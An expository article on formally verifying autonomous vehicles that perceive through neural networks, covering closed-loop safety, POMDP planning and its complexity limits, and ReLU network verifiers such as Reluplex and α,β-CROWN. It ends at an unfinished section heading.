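# Formally verifying autonomous vehicles that perceive through a neural network

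## The driving loop and what a proof about it says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Vehicles that drive or park themselves are far more complicated. They move through a continuum of positions and speeds, and their sensor readings pass through a neural network, a mathematical function with many numerical settings that a computer has fitted to example data.

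Nobody can write down exactly what such a network should compute. Engineers train a network to recognize pedestrians because "there is a pedestrian in this image", unlike a factorial, has no definition. A specification for the vehicle therefore has to state some other property, such as that small changes in the sensor reading don't change the network's output or, closer to what passengers care about, that the vehicle never leaves its lane or hits anything.

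### Once round the loop

The vehicle's physical state consists of its position, heading and speed, along with anything relevant around it. A sensor turns that state into a reading, such as an image. The network turns the reading into a percept, which is a discrete label or estimate. The decision-making part of the vehicle receives only the percept and uses it to pick an action. The vehicle then moves, and the sensor takes its next reading from the new state. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop.

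*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. Its loop has the same parts as a car's. The state is the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its nose and the line. A camera takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. A 24-layer network named TaxiNet estimates the distance and angle from each image, and a controller uses the estimates to steer. Boeing's requirements apply to the aircraft, not the network. The aircraft must never stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

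TaxiNet's estimates were off by about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average. Whether that is good enough depends on how the errors play out in the driving loop. Each error changes the steering, which changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next image the network receives. Errors that alternate between left and right may cancel, while smaller errors that are always in the same direction can carry the aircraft off the tarmac. The same position can also produce many different images, depending on the light, the weather and the condition of the lens. The estimate at a given position is therefore random, even though the network always gives the same estimate for the same image.

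### The parking problem

The mathematics is easier to follow on a much smaller system. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) describes a car in a square area four units on a side, with two parking spots. The car's physical state is a pair of real coordinates between 0 and 4, and the car may start anywhere. A network with a single hidden layer of 14 units takes the coordinates and outputs a probability for each cell of a four-by-four grid. The percept is the cell with the highest probability.

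The car has five actions: up, down, left, right and park. It may park only when the percept matches the cell of the spot it currently prefers. Every move covers 1.0 unit. Moves up and down work as intended, but a move left or right has a 0.2 probability of also taking the car one unit up. The car starts out preferring one spot and, whenever the other is nearer (measured between grid cells), switches with probability 0.5. It receives a reward of 1,000 when the percept is the cell of its preferred spot and no reward otherwise. A discount factor reduces later rewards, which favors parking quickly.

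This network takes two coordinates as input instead of a camera image, which in TaxiNet contains 216,000 numbers (360 by 200 pixels in three colours). In effect, the car has a perfect position sensor, unaffected by weather or glare, and the network reduces the position to one of 16 labels before the decision-making part receives it. A proof about the parking car therefore covers decisions made with coarse perception. It does not apply to a car with a camera unless someone also accounts for the camera.

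The reward depends on the percept, so a car that stops anywhere in the learned cell collects the full amount, however far it is from the spot itself. A strategy can therefore be provably the best for the reward as written and still park badly. Even this toy problem supports Albarghouthi's remark that specification may well be harder than verification.

### Acting on a hidden state

The standard model for choosing actions on such partial information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six ingredients:

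- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$;
- a set of observations;
- an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the parking problem, the observation consists of the percept and the currently preferred spot. Each position always yields the same percept, so the only randomness comes from the drift and the changes of preference.

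A rule that chooses each action from the latest percept alone is usually poor. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that, under such a rule, would do the same thing at every corridor junction that looks alike. They propose keeping a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the vehicle might be in, given its past actions and percepts. If the belief is computed correctly, no further detail about the past would improve the vehicle's choices, so a strategy can be a rule from beliefs to actions. Keeping only the most likely state would not be enough, because the best action can also depend on how certain the vehicle is. A car that is 51 per cent sure of its position may do well to make a move mainly for the percept that will follow, but the same move would be wasted if the car were 99 per cent sure.

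After each action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state, based on the old belief and the possible motions. The factor in front multiplies that by the probability of the observation in the new state, and the denominator makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. For continuous positions, an integral replaces the sum.

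Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for four squares in a row. The third is the goal, which the robot can recognise, and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a robot that meets a wall stays put. The robot starts with a belief of one third on each square other than the goal. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief across the four squares is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Not seeing the goal is therefore evidence of where the robot is, though in this example it never makes the robot certain.

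The same arithmetic applies to the parking car. In an invented example, the car is equally likely to be at A, the point (0.5, 0.5), or at B, the point (0.5, 0.95), and the network outputs the bottom-left cell for both. In the next column, the learned border between the two lowest cells is at a height of 0.9 instead of 1. The car moves right, and the new percept is the second cell up in the second column. From A, this happens only if the car drifts, which has probability 0.2. From B, it happens either way, because the car arrives at a height of 0.95 without drift and 1.95 with it, both above the border. The weights for A and B therefore change from 0.5 each to 0.1 and 0.5. Dividing by their total, 0.6, gives a probability of five sixths that the car started from B.

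With perfectly square cells, the percept would have revealed the drift but nothing about A or B, because every move shifts the car by exactly one cell width. Because the learned cells are crooked, the percept also carries information about A or B, if whoever computes the belief knows where the cells' borders are.

### What kind of function the network is

Those borders can be computed because the hidden layer is made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the larger of the result and zero. An example in Albarghouthi's book computes max(0, 2x + 1), which is zero until x reaches −0.5 and then rises in a straight line. A network made of ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions and the network computes a single linear formula within each.

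The parking network has few pieces. Each hidden unit switches on across a straight line in the plane, and 14 lines can cut a plane into at most 106 pieces. Each piece is a polyhedron, a region with flat faces (in two dimensions, a polygon) that a finite list of linear inequalities describes exactly. A computer can store such a region without rounding it to a grid, intersect it with another and check whether one contains the other. Within each piece, two cells score equally along a straight line, so the positions that share a percept also form polygons. TaxiNet's dense layers use a different unit, the ELU, whose graph is curved below zero, so flat-faced regions can only approximate its behaviour.

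### One test and one proof

A test checks the network's output for one input, while a proof covers a whole set of inputs. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write the general claim as an implication: if the input $x$ belongs to a set $\mathcal{X}$, then the output $f(x)$ belongs to a set $\mathcal{Y}$. For the parking car, $\mathcal{X}$ might be all positions within 0.1 of some point, and $\mathcal{Y}$ all outputs in which one particular cell scores highest. Testing can't cover every position in $\mathcal{X}$ because there are infinitely many.

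A verifier covers all possible inputs at once by computing with sets instead of individual numbers. Albarghouthi illustrates the simplest version, interval arithmetic, on a network that computes 2x + y and passes the result through a ReLU. If x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 2 and 3, the output must lie between 2 and 5. Finding these bounds takes two calculations, one for each bound, and they hold for every pair of inputs in those ranges.

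In another of his examples, a network adds x to −x, so its output is always zero. Interval arithmetic does not track how the two terms are related, so for x between 0 and 1 it returns the range from −1 to 1. That range is an over-approximation, a set certain to contain every true output and possibly many values the network never produces. If the specification requires an output below 0.5, the network meets it, but interval arithmetic cannot confirm this. Richer shapes, which record how quantities depend on one another, give the exact answer of zero here but take more computation.

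Liu and colleagues define the terms for this trade-off. A verification method is sound if the property really holds whenever the method returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" corresponds to a real violation. Over-approximation preserves soundness but sacrifices completeness. This suits safety work, because a false proof could put a dangerous vehicle on the road, while a missed proof leads to wasted effort or an overcautious design. A counterexample, which is a concrete input whose output breaks the rule, is evidence of danger, but a failed proof from an incomplete method is not.

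Soundness is always relative to a model. A sound proof about the parking car assumes that sideways moves drift with probability 0.2. If the true probability on a wet surface is 0.4, the proof is still correct for the model, but it doesn't apply to the real car on that surface.

### Stability, safety and synthesis

People use the word "verified" for answers to three different questions about such a vehicle. One is whether the network's output is stable. Researchers call a classifier robust at a given input if every input within some small distance of it receives the same label. This definition covers only the network, and Liu and colleagues expressly exclude closed-loop safety from their survey. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on networks that locate key points, also distinguishes work that treats a network in isolation from work on the safety of the system around it.

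Stability does not imply safety. A parking network that output the bottom-left cell for every position would be stable, but it would give the car no information about where it is. Safety also does not require stability everywhere. Close to a border between two cells, a tiny shift in position unavoidably changes the percept, but the change does no harm if the strategy moves the car to the right in both cells.

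Whether a vehicle is safe in closed loop depends on the network, the strategy and the motion together. The engineer fixes all three and asks whether any run from the permitted starting states can reach a forbidden one or, as Păsăreanu and colleagues ask of the taxiing aircraft, how likely that is. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), each step of a set-based proof must bound the observations that the current states can produce, then the actions the controller can take on those observations, then the states those actions lead to. The next step starts from this last set, so any slack in it carries forward.

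Some closed-loop proofs avoid the hardest part of this chain by starting from a finished estimate of the state. *From Decoupled to Coupled* distinguishes these proofs, which are about neural controllers, from proofs that keep a vision network inside the loop. The controllers are mostly small, with a few fully connected layers, and comparatively easy to verify. But these proofs hold only as far as the estimate can be trusted, and getting a reliable estimate is most of the problem for a camera-guided car.

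Synthesis means finding the best strategy for a given vehicle and perception system. For the parking car, Yan and colleagues seek the rule from beliefs to actions that has the greatest expected discounted reward. Unless the reward function penalises collisions heavily enough, this strategy may be unsafe, allowing a small chance of a crash in return for an earlier arrival. It is also hard to find. Value iteration, the classical method, builds a strategy by looking one step further ahead at a time, but its exact form is unworkable when the state is both continuous and hidden.

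## Why exact value iteration fails when the state is continuous and hidden

Value iteration computes the most reward a vehicle can expect from each belief, first with one decision left, then with two, and so on, using the results of each round to compute the next. For a problem with two states, the first few rounds fit on a page.

### One parking bay

A car approaches a single parking bay, which is either free or occupied and stays that way. Let b be the probability that the bay is free. Parking ends the task and gives a reward of 10 if the bay is free and −50 if it is occupied, while waiting gives no reward. With one decision left, parking has an expected reward of 10b − 50(1 − b), or 60b − 50. This is positive only when b is above 5/6, so the car should still wait when b is 0.8.

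The car now has two decisions and a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the bay is free or occupied. Looking earns no reward and uses up one decision. A discount factor of 0.9 multiplies any reward that comes one step later. If b is 0.5, the detector reads "free" half the time. By Bayes' rule, that reading raises b to 0.9, where parking is worth 60 × 0.9 − 50 = 4. An "occupied" reading lowers b to 0.1, where waiting is best. Looking first is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8. Waiting is worth 0, and parking without looking would lose 20 on average.

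The general form of this calculation is the Bellman backup. The value function $V_n(b)$ is the greatest expected discounted reward available from belief $b$ with $n$ decisions left. One more decision gives

$$V_{n+1}(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s R(s,a)\,b(s) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V_n(b^{a,o}) \Big]$$

The first sum is the expected immediate reward of action $a$. The second adds up the values of the beliefs $b^{a,o}$ that would follow each possible observation $o$, weighted by the observation's probability. The discount factor is $\gamma$. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) lists two common objectives, the sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps and the discounted sum over infinitely many steps. For the discounted sum, repeated backups converge to the value function that a planner needs.

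A third decision raises the value at b = 0.5 from 1.8 to about 3.1. The best plan now looks a second time after a "free" reading and parks only if the second reading agrees. This calculation assumes that the two readings err independently. A network that misreads a bay because of glare will probably misread the next frame too, and a planner that treats the two frames as independent evidence will park with too much confidence.

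### Plans as straight lines

The formula asks for a value at every belief, and even the bay has infinitely many beliefs. Value iteration gets round this by storing plans instead. A fixed plan has one expected reward if the bay is free and another if it is occupied. This pair of numbers is the plan's alpha-vector. These are the plans for two decisions, leaving out those that waste the first decision on waiting and then park:

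| Plan | Reward if free | Reward if occupied | Where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | b below 0.36 |
| Park at once | 10 | −50 | b above 0.96 |
| Look, park only on a "free" reading | 8.1 | −4.5 | b between 0.36 and 0.96 |
| Look, park on either reading | 9 | −45 | nowhere |
| Look, park only on an "occupied" reading | 0.9 | −40.5 | nowhere |
| Look, park on neither reading | 0 | 0 | ties with waiting |

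At belief b, a plan is worth b times its first number plus (1 − b) times its second, which is a straight line when plotted against b. The car can choose the best plan for its belief, so the value function is the upper edge of all the lines. Here it stays at zero, then rises gently, then steeply. With three states the lines become planes, and with more states they become hyperplanes, but the value function is still their maximum.

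A maximum of straight lines always bends upwards, and the bend measures the value of information. At b = 0.5 the car's expected reward is 1.8. If it knew the bay's true state, its expected reward would be 5, because it would park half the time for a reward of 10 and wait otherwise. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth up to 3.2.

Three lines are enough to describe the bay's value at every belief from 0 to 1. This compact description is the exact method's great strength on finite problems, but its drawback is the number of lines each backup creates.

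### How the number of plans explodes

To build a longer plan, choose a first action and then, for each observation that might follow, choose one of the existing plans to carry out next. With $N$ existing plans and $|O|$ observations, there are $N^{|O|}$ ways to fill in the second part. A backup can therefore turn $N$ alpha-vectors into

$$|A| \times N^{|O|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. In the bay, looking has two possible readings and there were two one-step plans, park and wait, which is why the table has four plans that begin with a look.

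The parking problem has five actions and 32 possible observations (two preferred spots times 16 percepts), which Yan and colleagues call agent states. Value iteration starts with a single vector of zeros for a car with no decisions left. The first backup gives 5 vectors, and the second gives up to 5 × 5³², or about 10²³. A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need more than three million years. After the third backup, the number of vectors could have 739 digits.

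These figures are upper limits. A car that moves one unit from a known cell can reach only a few others, so most of the 32 observations cannot follow a given action. Even if only four could, the count would be 5 after the first backup, 3,125 after the second and about 5 × 10¹⁴ after the third.

Solvers also prune, discarding any vector that is not the best at any belief. In the bay, pruning cuts the six plans in the table to three. Pruning cannot always keep the number of vectors manageable, though, because the value function itself can need exponentially many of them, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026). Yan and colleagues prove that an exact version of value iteration works for their model and that each step produces functions a computer can store. However, they conclude that it does not scale, because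 the number of functions grows exponentially with the number of agent states.

Two or three backups would not be enough anyway. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) gives a bound on what a planner loses by ignoring everything after step $N$:

$$\epsilon_N = \frac{\gamma^N \max|r|}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\max|r|$ is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. The parking car can collect at most 1,000 per step, so with a discount factor of, say, 0.9, its discounted total can't exceed 10,000. The bound then guarantees a value within one point of the true value after 88 backups.

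### From lists of numbers to functions

So far, every belief has been a short list of numbers. The belief about the bay takes one number, and the belief about the robot in the four-square corridor takes three, since the four probabilities sum to one. The parking car could be at any point in a square, so the belief about its position is a probability density, a surface over the square with a total volume of one beneath it. No fixed number of measurements determines an arbitrary surface, so the space of beliefs has infinitely many dimensions.

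The backup keeps its form. An alpha-vector becomes an alpha-function, which gives the value of one fixed plan from each position, and a plan's value at a belief becomes an integral:

$$\langle \alpha, b \rangle = \int \alpha(s)\, b(s)\, ds$$

The sum over observations remains a sum, because the network has only finitely many percepts. Yan and colleagues build on a 2006 proof by Porta and colleagues that a maximum over alpha-functions still represents the value when the state is continuous, provided observations and actions are discrete. But a computer has to store, multiply and integrate these functions, and a function on a continuum need not have a finite description.

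A belief that starts as a bell-shaped density over the square can be described by five numbers, two for the centre and three for the spread. If the car then receives a percept whose cell has crooked sides, every position outside the cell gets probability zero, which cuts off the sides of the bell. If the car's next move has some random error in distance, the cut edges blur, and the next percept cuts the blurred shape along different borders. After a few steps, no short formula describes the belief, and even the total probability inside a cell, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule, requires numerical integration.

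The alpha-functions have a similar problem. In the parking problem, the reward for the plan "move right" depends on the learned cell in which the car lands, so the plan's alpha-function jumps at every position from which the car would land on a relevant border. Those positions form two copies of the network's border, one shifted one unit left and the other shifted one unit left and one unit down because of the drift. Each further move adds more shifted copies. The pieces remain polygons as long as the moves are straight, but a car that steers along arcs can have pieces with curved edges, and a penalty that varies smoothly with the distance to a wall leaves no flat pieces.

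One response is to restrict the alpha-functions to a convenient form. Porta and colleagues used mixtures of Gaussians, but these are poorly suited to a perception network whose output jumps at a boundary. Yan and colleagues instead restrict the model so that piecewise-constant alpha-functions with finitely many pieces suffice.

### What a grid costs

The most common response is to divide the continuous state space into cells, treat each cell as a state and go back to alpha-vectors. At 100 cells per coordinate, the parking square becomes 10,000 states. A car in traffic with one other vehicle needs six coordinates, four for its own position, heading and speed and two for the other vehicle's distance and speed. That makes 100⁶, or 10¹², states. A single alpha-vector then holds a trillion numbers and takes up 8 terabytes at the usual 8 bytes per number. Adding a pedestrian's position multiplies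 the number of states by 10,000.

The table of motions is larger still. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) uses a plain representation in which each action has a square table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. For six coordinates, this table has 10²⁴ entries. Nearly all would be zero, and good software would not store them, but even the list of states is too long for value iteration to process repeatedly.

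A grid also changes the problem. Dividing the four-unit parking area into 100 rows makes each row 0.04 units high. In the earlier invented example, the learned border in the second column lay at a height of 0.9, which is halfway up the 23rd row. The grid therefore treats positions in that row as a single state even though some produce one percept and some another. A modeller might assign each percept a probability of one half, but the model would then treat repeated readings from one position as independent evidence, when the network would give the same percept every time. Alternatively, the modeller can treat both percepts as possible at every position in the row. This keeps a safety proof sound, but the proof must also cover runs that the real car could never make. Finer cells reduce the error but increase the number of states.

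### Limits on every algorithm

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) gave strong reasons to doubt that a better algorithm could avoid these difficulties, even for finitely many states. Researchers already knew that planning takes polynomial time when the vehicle can see its true state, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They showed that hiding the state makes planning over a finite horizon PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Such problems may take exponential time, although nobody has proved that they must.

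Settling for a good strategy instead of the best one does not help in general. Lusena and colleagues proved that, unless every PSPACE problem can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a history-based strategy within a fixed fraction of the best for every POMDP. They note that fast algorithms may still do well on many particular problems. A given parking problem may be one of them.

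If there is no limit on how long the vehicle may act, some questions become undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this by adapting a result about probabilistic automata, which are machines with finitely many states where each letter of an input string causes a random move. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether some string succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. If the letters stand for a car's actions, the string is a plan for a car with no sensors. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) concludes that planning with sensors is also undecidable, since planning without them is a special case. A plan can be any length, so a search that has failed so far cannot rule out that a longer plan would succeed.

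Madani, Hanks and Condon's undecidability results cover discounted reward, undiscounted reward and the avoidance of bad states. In each case the question is whether some strategy beats an exact threshold. Approximating the best value is a different task, and there the objectives part ways:

| Objective, with finitely many states | Does some strategy beat an exact threshold? | Can an algorithm approximate the best value to any accuracy? |
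|---|---|---|
| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | Decidable, PSPACE-complete | Yes |
| Discounted reward over an endless run | Undecidable | Yes |
| Probability of ever reaching a target | Undecidable | No |
| Probability of avoiding bad states for ever | Undecidable | Yes |

Comparing the discounted reward with a threshold is undecidable, but the bound $\epsilon_N$ makes the reward easy to approximate in principle. A planner can solve the problem exactly for $N$ steps, since there are finitely many plans of that length, and $\epsilon_N$ limits how much the remaining steps can add or subtract. Increasing $N$ therefore narrows the range containing the true value to any desired width. The computation eventually determines whether the value is above or below the threshold, unless the two are exactly equal, in which case it never ends. This does not matter in practice if an engineer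 can accept a small error, such as one point in 10,000.

Without a discount, reaching a target after a million steps counts as much as reaching it after ten. Looking $N$ steps ahead then gives a lower bound on the chance of success, but no limit on what a longer plan could add. Fijalkow and colleagues note that it follows from earlier work by Condon and Lipton that no algorithm can reliably separate problems where the best probability of reaching the target exceeds 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3. "The car eventually parks" is therefore harder for an algorithm than "the car never hits anything", whose best probability can be approximated in every finite POMDP, according to a 2025 result that they cite.

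That is good for safety, but the computation may still be enormous. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) notes that even deciding whether some strategy stays safe with probability 1 is EXPTIME-hard, so the worst-case running time for problems in this class provably grows exponentially.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proposes using discounted reward as a stand-in for safety, with a penalty for crashing and a discount factor close to 1. With a factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 1, a crash at step 30 lowers the score by only 0.04, so a strategy that merely postpones the crash scores almost as well as a safe one. With a factor of 0.999, the same crash lowers the score by 0.97. The paper proves that a factor close enough to 1 brings the discounted score as close as desired to the probability of staying safe, though in general the two never match exactly. A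 factor closer to 1 also requires a longer horizon. By the formula for $\epsilon_N$, an error of at most 0.01 takes 66 steps with a factor of 0.9 and about 11,500 with a factor of 0.999.

Fijalkow and colleagues study POMDPs in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. For this class, unlike for POMDPs in general, they give an algorithm that approximates the probability of reaching a target to any accuracy, in triply exponential time. A parking car with perfectly square cells would have this property, though its state would still be continuous, because the percept would always reveal whether the car had drifted. The property can fail when the cells are crooked. In the earlier example, a car at point B that moves right receives the same percept whether or not it drifts, so two positions remain possible.

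All of these results are for models with finitely many states. The negative results also hold for continuous models in general, because a continuous model can reproduce a finite one by using regions as states. The positive results do not automatically extend to continuous models, because although a discount still makes the distant future negligible for the parking car, solving the first $N$ steps requires backups on functions over a continuum, which must first be expressed in a form a computer can carry out.

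### When the controller is already fixed

The analysis above is about finding the best strategy. Checking whether an existing controller is safe is a different problem. Fixing the controller removes the maximum over actions from the backup formula, and with it the need to compare plans at every belief.

The parking bay shows how much simpler it is to check a fixed rule. Under the rule "look once and park on a free reading", the car parks in an occupied bay with probability 0.1. If the rule requires two free readings and the errors are independent, the probability is 0.01. Neither figure depends on b, because the person checking the rule can consider the occupied and free cases separately, even though the car doesn't know which one it is in. An alpha-vector is the same kind of result, since it gives the value of one fixed plan from each true state. The explosion in exact value iteration came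 from having to keep so many of these vectors at once.

A useful controller usually needs some memory. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) notes that memory matters in POMDPs even for suboptimal strategies, whereas a vehicle that sees its true state can reach a target optimally without any. A small amount of memory need not cause trouble. Lusena and colleagues treat a controller with finitely many memory settings as a memoryless one acting on pairs of a state and a setting. With 1,000 states and 4 settings, a verifier must track 4,000 pairs. They mention a standard maze problem in which one bit of memory is enough for the best strategy.

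A controller that computes a full belief and acts on it is harder to check, even though its rule is fixed, because the belief is part of the controller's memory and the analysis must again handle its many dimensions. A short rule can also distinguish an enormous number of histories. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that computing the expected reward of a given strategy with a short description, over a finite number of steps, is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Finding the best such strategy is complete for the harder class NP^PP, but even checking a given one can take a lot of computation.

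For a simple controller that reacts to each percept, the remaining difficulties are the continuous state and the network. Suppose the parking car starts in the second column at a height between 0.85 and 0.95, and its controller moves it up from the lowest cell and left from the cell above. The car goes up if it starts below the learned border at 0.9, but if it starts above the border it goes left and may drift. A proof has to cover both cases, including starting positions just either side of the border, so it depends on exactly which positions produce which percept.

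## What can be proved about the neural network on its own

For the parking network, a computer can list exactly which positions produce each percept, because the 14 hidden units divide the plane into at most 106 pieces. The undivided plane counts as one piece, each unit's line adds one, and each of the 91 points where two lines can cross adds one more (1 + 14 + 91 = 106). The polygons that share a percept make up its preimage, the set of all inputs that give that output. A planner can use this preimage as a map.

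The count stays small because there are only two inputs. Fourteen units have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations of on and off, and no more than 106 of them fit on a plane. A single layer of $n$ units with $d$ inputs has at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$$

pieces. With three inputs, 14 units allow 470, and with 14 or more inputs all 16,384 combinations can occur. A camera image has more inputs than most layers have units, so geometry no longer rules anything out and the limit is 2ⁿ. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

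### Why no known method is always fast

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Given an input that violates a property, running the network once confirms the violation. But no known algorithm always finds such an input quickly, and one that did would also solve many other search problems for which no fast method is known.

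This is because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose each input x lies between 0 and 1. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it penalises anything other than "false" or "true". The condition "A or B or not C" becomes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. If the network adds up these terms for every variable and condition, it outputs zero for some input if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Determining whether the output can be zero is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. Developers of verifiers use networks built on this principle to look for bugs in their tools, because the right answer is known in advance.

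NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Many questions about networks trained to steer cars turn out to be much easier, since these networks are not built to encode logic problems.

### Solving a two-unit network exactly

In an invented example, x is a car's distance to the left of its line, from −1 to 1, and a network computes the steering correction

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

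The correction is zero to the right of the line, grows with the distance to the left, and levels off at 0.5. It must never exceed 0.6.

The direct method checks every combination of units being on or off. With both units off, y is 0. With only the first on, x lies between 0 and 0.5 and y equals x. With both on, y is 0.5. Having only the second on is impossible, because x would have to be below 0 and above 0.5 at once. The largest correction is 0.5, so the requirement holds. This method takes four cases for two units and 2ⁿ for n units.

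Reluplex avoids most of the cases by putting off the choice between on and off. It is an SMT solver, a program that combines logical search with arithmetic, and it looks for a violation. It starts by treating each unit's input and output as separate quantities that may temporarily disagree. In a simplified run, the solver tries to push y just past 0.6 by setting x a little above 0.6. The second unit should then output about 0.1, and correcting its output brings y back to 0.5. Raising x to 0.7 raises the second unit's output to 0.2, and y is 0.5 again. After repairing the same unit a set number of times, the solver splits the problem into two cases. If the second unit is off, x is at most 0.5 and so is y. If it is on, y is exactly 0.5. Neither case allows a violation, which completes the proof.

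Katz and colleagues tried this on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which give the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. The networks are a compact replacement for a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which stored the alerting logic that the system's designers had derived by solving a POMDP. On 42 networks, Reluplex proved that an intruder directly ahead never leads to a "clear of conflict" advisory. Checking a property about distant, slower intruders took four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the solver timed out on the other four. The check needed about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states in a single network. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often gave bounds that settled all the others.

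### Bounding the output instead

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. Interval arithmetic puts the first unit's output between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. This range is too wide to show that y stays below 0.6.

Linear bounds do better because they keep track of x. Over the range from −1 to 1, the first unit's output never exceeds the straight line (x + 1)/2. The second unit's output is never less than α(x − 0.5), for any slope α between 0 and 1. Together these give

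$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha\,(x-0.5)$$

With α = 0 the largest value is 1, no better than the bound from intervals. With α = 0.5 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75, which is the best any slope can achieve but still not enough.

Branch and bound splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part. If the first unit is off, x is at most 0, so the second is off too and y is 0. If the first is on, y equals x minus the second unit's output, and setting α = 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Splitting only the first unit is therefore enough to prove the requirement.

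The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, does the same on a far larger scale. It tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, uses the conditions from each split to tighten the bounds, and processes many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. Branch and bound on a ReLU network reaches an answer if given unlimited time, but users set a time limit, and a query that exceeds it leaves the property neither proved nor disproved.

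### What size of network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent measure of what verification tools can prove. Three tools solved all 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of those problems had originally taken days or gone unsolved. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

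That 94 per cent success rate is weak evidence about cars, because it depends on which questions people submitted. Nearly a third of them concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. On classifiers of 32-by-32-pixel images with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the same tool answered 160 of 200 questions within 100 seconds each, after the proposers had removed the easiest ones. Only 18 questions involve the competition's largest network, which has 138 million parameters, and some of those allow only one pixel to change.

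Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it lowers the network's accuracy. One competition network was trained this way to withstand changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in every pixel. It correctly classifies 57 per cent of a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and would stay the same under any such change for 35 per cent of the set.

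Reliable public figures for the networks in production cars in 2026 are hard to find. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) already describes driving networks with millions of neurons and images with millions of pixels. A single two-megapixel colour camera produces six million numbers per frame, about 2,000 times as many as each of the 32-by-32 pictures contains. The competition's object detector takes 52-by-52-pixel images, and its designers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one to simplify verification.

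Verifiers face obstacles besides size. For *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues trained a network of 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a Lego road for a small robot car. Two verifiers, Reluplex and BaB, did not support some of the network's operations, nnenum stopped with an error, and ERAN returned no result either way. When each pixel of a normalised image could change by up to 0.001, a fifth verifier, NNV, placed the centre between columns 9 and 107 of the 112-pixel-wide image. At 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. The researchers took this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the bounds may be wider than the network's true range of outputs.

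Verifiers also contain mistakes. In the competition, 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such answers, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Which pictures should the proof cover?

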